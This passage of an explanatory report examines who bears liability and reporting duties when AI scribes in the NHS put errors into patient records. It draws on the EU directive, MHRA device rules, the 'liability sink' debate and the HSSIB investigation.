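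The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers stand-alone software and prevents suppliers from limiting this liability by contract. It also allows courts to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this too difficult to prove. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026. A patient there could then have a claim against a scribe supplier that a patient in England would not have.

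Even there, the patient would have to prove that the scribe was defective. A supplier would probably reply that every scribe makes mistakes and that it told doctors to check each note. The instruction to review might therefore protect the supplier as well as the patient. In Great Britain, the Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act and planned to consult on changes in the second half of 2026.

### Who has to report the error

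Device status has little effect on whether Mrs Carter can claim, but it changes what the supplier has to find out and report. The duties NHS England describes differ as follows:

| Duty | The scribe is a device | The scribe is not a device |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier assesses clinical risk under DCB0129 | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier monitors the product after sale | Required by device law | Depends on the contract and the supplier's own policy |
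| Supplier reports serious incidents to the MHRA | Required by device law | No equivalent duty |
| Supplier sends trend and summary reports to the MHRA | Required by device law | No equivalent duty |
| Practice or hospital reports the problem | Local incident system, and the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme | Local incident system |

For a medical device, a serious incident includes an event that might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health, even if no one was harmed. If Mrs Carter's scribe were a device, a supplier that learned of the wrong entry would have to consider whether the entry met that definition. The supplier of a non-device scribe could correct the fault without telling a regulator.

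The MHRA therefore receives fewer reports about the scribes it does not regulate, though they may make the same mistakes as those it does. Local reports depend on someone recognising that software was involved. The colleague who doubled the dose would see an ordinary medication list. If anyone reported the fall, they might call it a prescribing error and not mention the scribe. A GP who corrected the line before signing would have little reason to report the mistake.

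Errors can also go unreported when the software is a medical device. Many clinicians seem not to know that Yellow Card covers AI devices, according to responses to a call for evidence by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up to advise the government (Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*). Patients are finding errors too. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) began with concerns that patients had raised with their local Healthwatch, a body that gathers people's views on health services. According to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), the errors involved drug names and diagnoses. A complaint to Healthwatch is useful, but it does not oblige a supplier to look for the same fault elsewhere.

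### The argument that the reviewer absorbs the blame

In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to diabetic eye screening. An AI tool that summarises documents had written in his GP record that he had type 2 diabetes and probable angina. His actual illness had been tonsillitis. The newsletter rationals reports, in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, that a member of staff had noticed problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. An NHS representative called it "a one-off case of human error".

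The software was not a scribe. The explanation is accurate in that someone did save the wrong file, but it leaves out that the software produced the false illness and that the design made it easy to save an uncorrected draft. Under that explanation, staff can be told to be more careful without any change to the tool.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots.

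Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, criticises policies that rely on a person to check an algorithm's output. He argues that people often cannot do this checking, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for them. He would require an organisation to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works, then seek public approval before adopting it.

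To apply Green's standard to an AI scribe, a hospital would have to measure what share of the scribe's errors its clinicians catch. The published evidence does not show this rate.

*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar argument about medicine. A clinician can draw legal liability away from an AI system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. The paper warns that the usual arrangement can reduce the doctor to a "sense check" on the software while leaving them accountable for the decision, and that this could worsen the distress clinicians feel after a patient is harmed.

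NHS cover weakens the financial side of this argument, because an employed doctor would not normally pay Mrs Carter's damages. The doctor could still face a complaint or a regulator's investigation, and would still know that a patient was hurt.

### The case for holding the signing clinician responsible

Mrs Carter's GP is the only professional who heard her say that she had stopped the tablets. The supplier cannot know this if the microphone missed it, and a safety officer would learn of it only by chance. A rule that makes the GP check the note gives the task to the person with the most information.

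GPs were already responsible for the record before AI scribes existed. A doctor who dictates a letter has to check what the secretary typed, and few people think that unfair. The MHRA kept to this position in its guidance on scribes, stating that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing and verifying what the software produces (MHRA, 2026).

Clear responsibility also makes careful review more likely. If the GP, the practice and the supplier each expected another to catch errors, perhaps none of them would read the note properly. And a doctor who faced no consequences for signing unread drafts would have less reason to read them.

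Scribes also differ from the systems that worry the critics most. The "liability sinks" paper is about AI that recommends a treatment, and the doctor may not understand how it reached its answer. Medical Protection says a doctor using such a system may face a claim for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice. A GP checking a scribe's note doesn't need to understand the model to judge whether Mrs Carter takes ramipril, and nobody would sue the GP for correcting that line.

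The disagreement is therefore about how much control the GP actually had. The GP had considerable control over a line on the screen that contradicted what the patient had said, less over a cough left out of a note reviewed at the end of a long day, and none over an update that made the scribe omit side effects for every patient.

This supports holding the GP responsible for the note, but not for everything that made the mistake likely. The practice decides how many patients the GP sees, whether there is time to check the drafts and whether the scribe imports old medication lists. The supplier decides how the software behaves and is the only one that can compare errors across all its customers. Elsayed likewise points out that clinicians are legally responsible while suppliers control design and updates. She proposes that organisations write down who is responsible for monitoring, correcting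 errors, handling incidents and telling patients.

The National Commission reached a similar view in September 2026. It recommended that contracts set out the manufacturer's and the provider's responsibilities, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of managing a product in use (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks, but was disappointed by the lack of specific recommendations for reform (Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*).

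Contracts can divide the cost and the work, but a regulator can still ask the GP why the note was wrong. Since small practices have little bargaining power, the Commission's approach would work better if the NHS negotiated minimum terms nationally.

### The investigation and the missing court cases

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an investigation on 6 August 2026 into how scribes have contributed or may contribute to patient harm, what risks they pose to patient safety, and how people understand accountability for that safety, locally and nationally (HSSIB, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*).

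HSSIB opened the investigation after national bodies and others raised possible safety problems. It found that adoption was accelerating, that earlier work had focused on efficiency, and that reporting systems for AI incidents might not be mature enough to reveal new risks. It will therefore have to look beyond existing reports to answer its first question. It could, for example, compare a sample of notes with their recordings, where hospitals still have them.

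HSSIB's investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so it will not directly examine a GP practice like Mrs Carter's, though its findings on accountability could still apply there. Mills & Reeve predicted from the phrase "generic AI systems" that HSSIB would concentrate on non-device scribes, but HSSIB uses the phrase to describe its method of analysis, not the products it will study.

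HSSIB investigates to improve safety and does not decide who is legally liable. It expects to report in summer 2027. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (September 2026), interim chief executive Rosie Benneyworth said HSSIB would consider the recommendations but gave no findings. A search in early December 2026 found no interim findings.

Court decisions offer even less guidance. Neither Clyde & Co nor Mills & Reeve cites a judgment or disciplinary decision about an error in an AI-written note. NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care when clinicians use AI. Cases about such errors may still exist, including ones decided in other countries or settled privately by hospitals.

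Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths in England and Wales, may deal with the question before the civil courts do. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (November 2026) predicts that coroners' decisions and warnings raising concerns about AI will "start appearing". It advises hospitals to be ready to identify, possibly years later, which product and version they used and how it affected a patient's care.

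Lawsuits over recording consent concern whether a patient agreed to the recording, so a patient could win one even if every word of the note was correct. Such a case would not decide who should pay for Mrs Carter's broken wrist.
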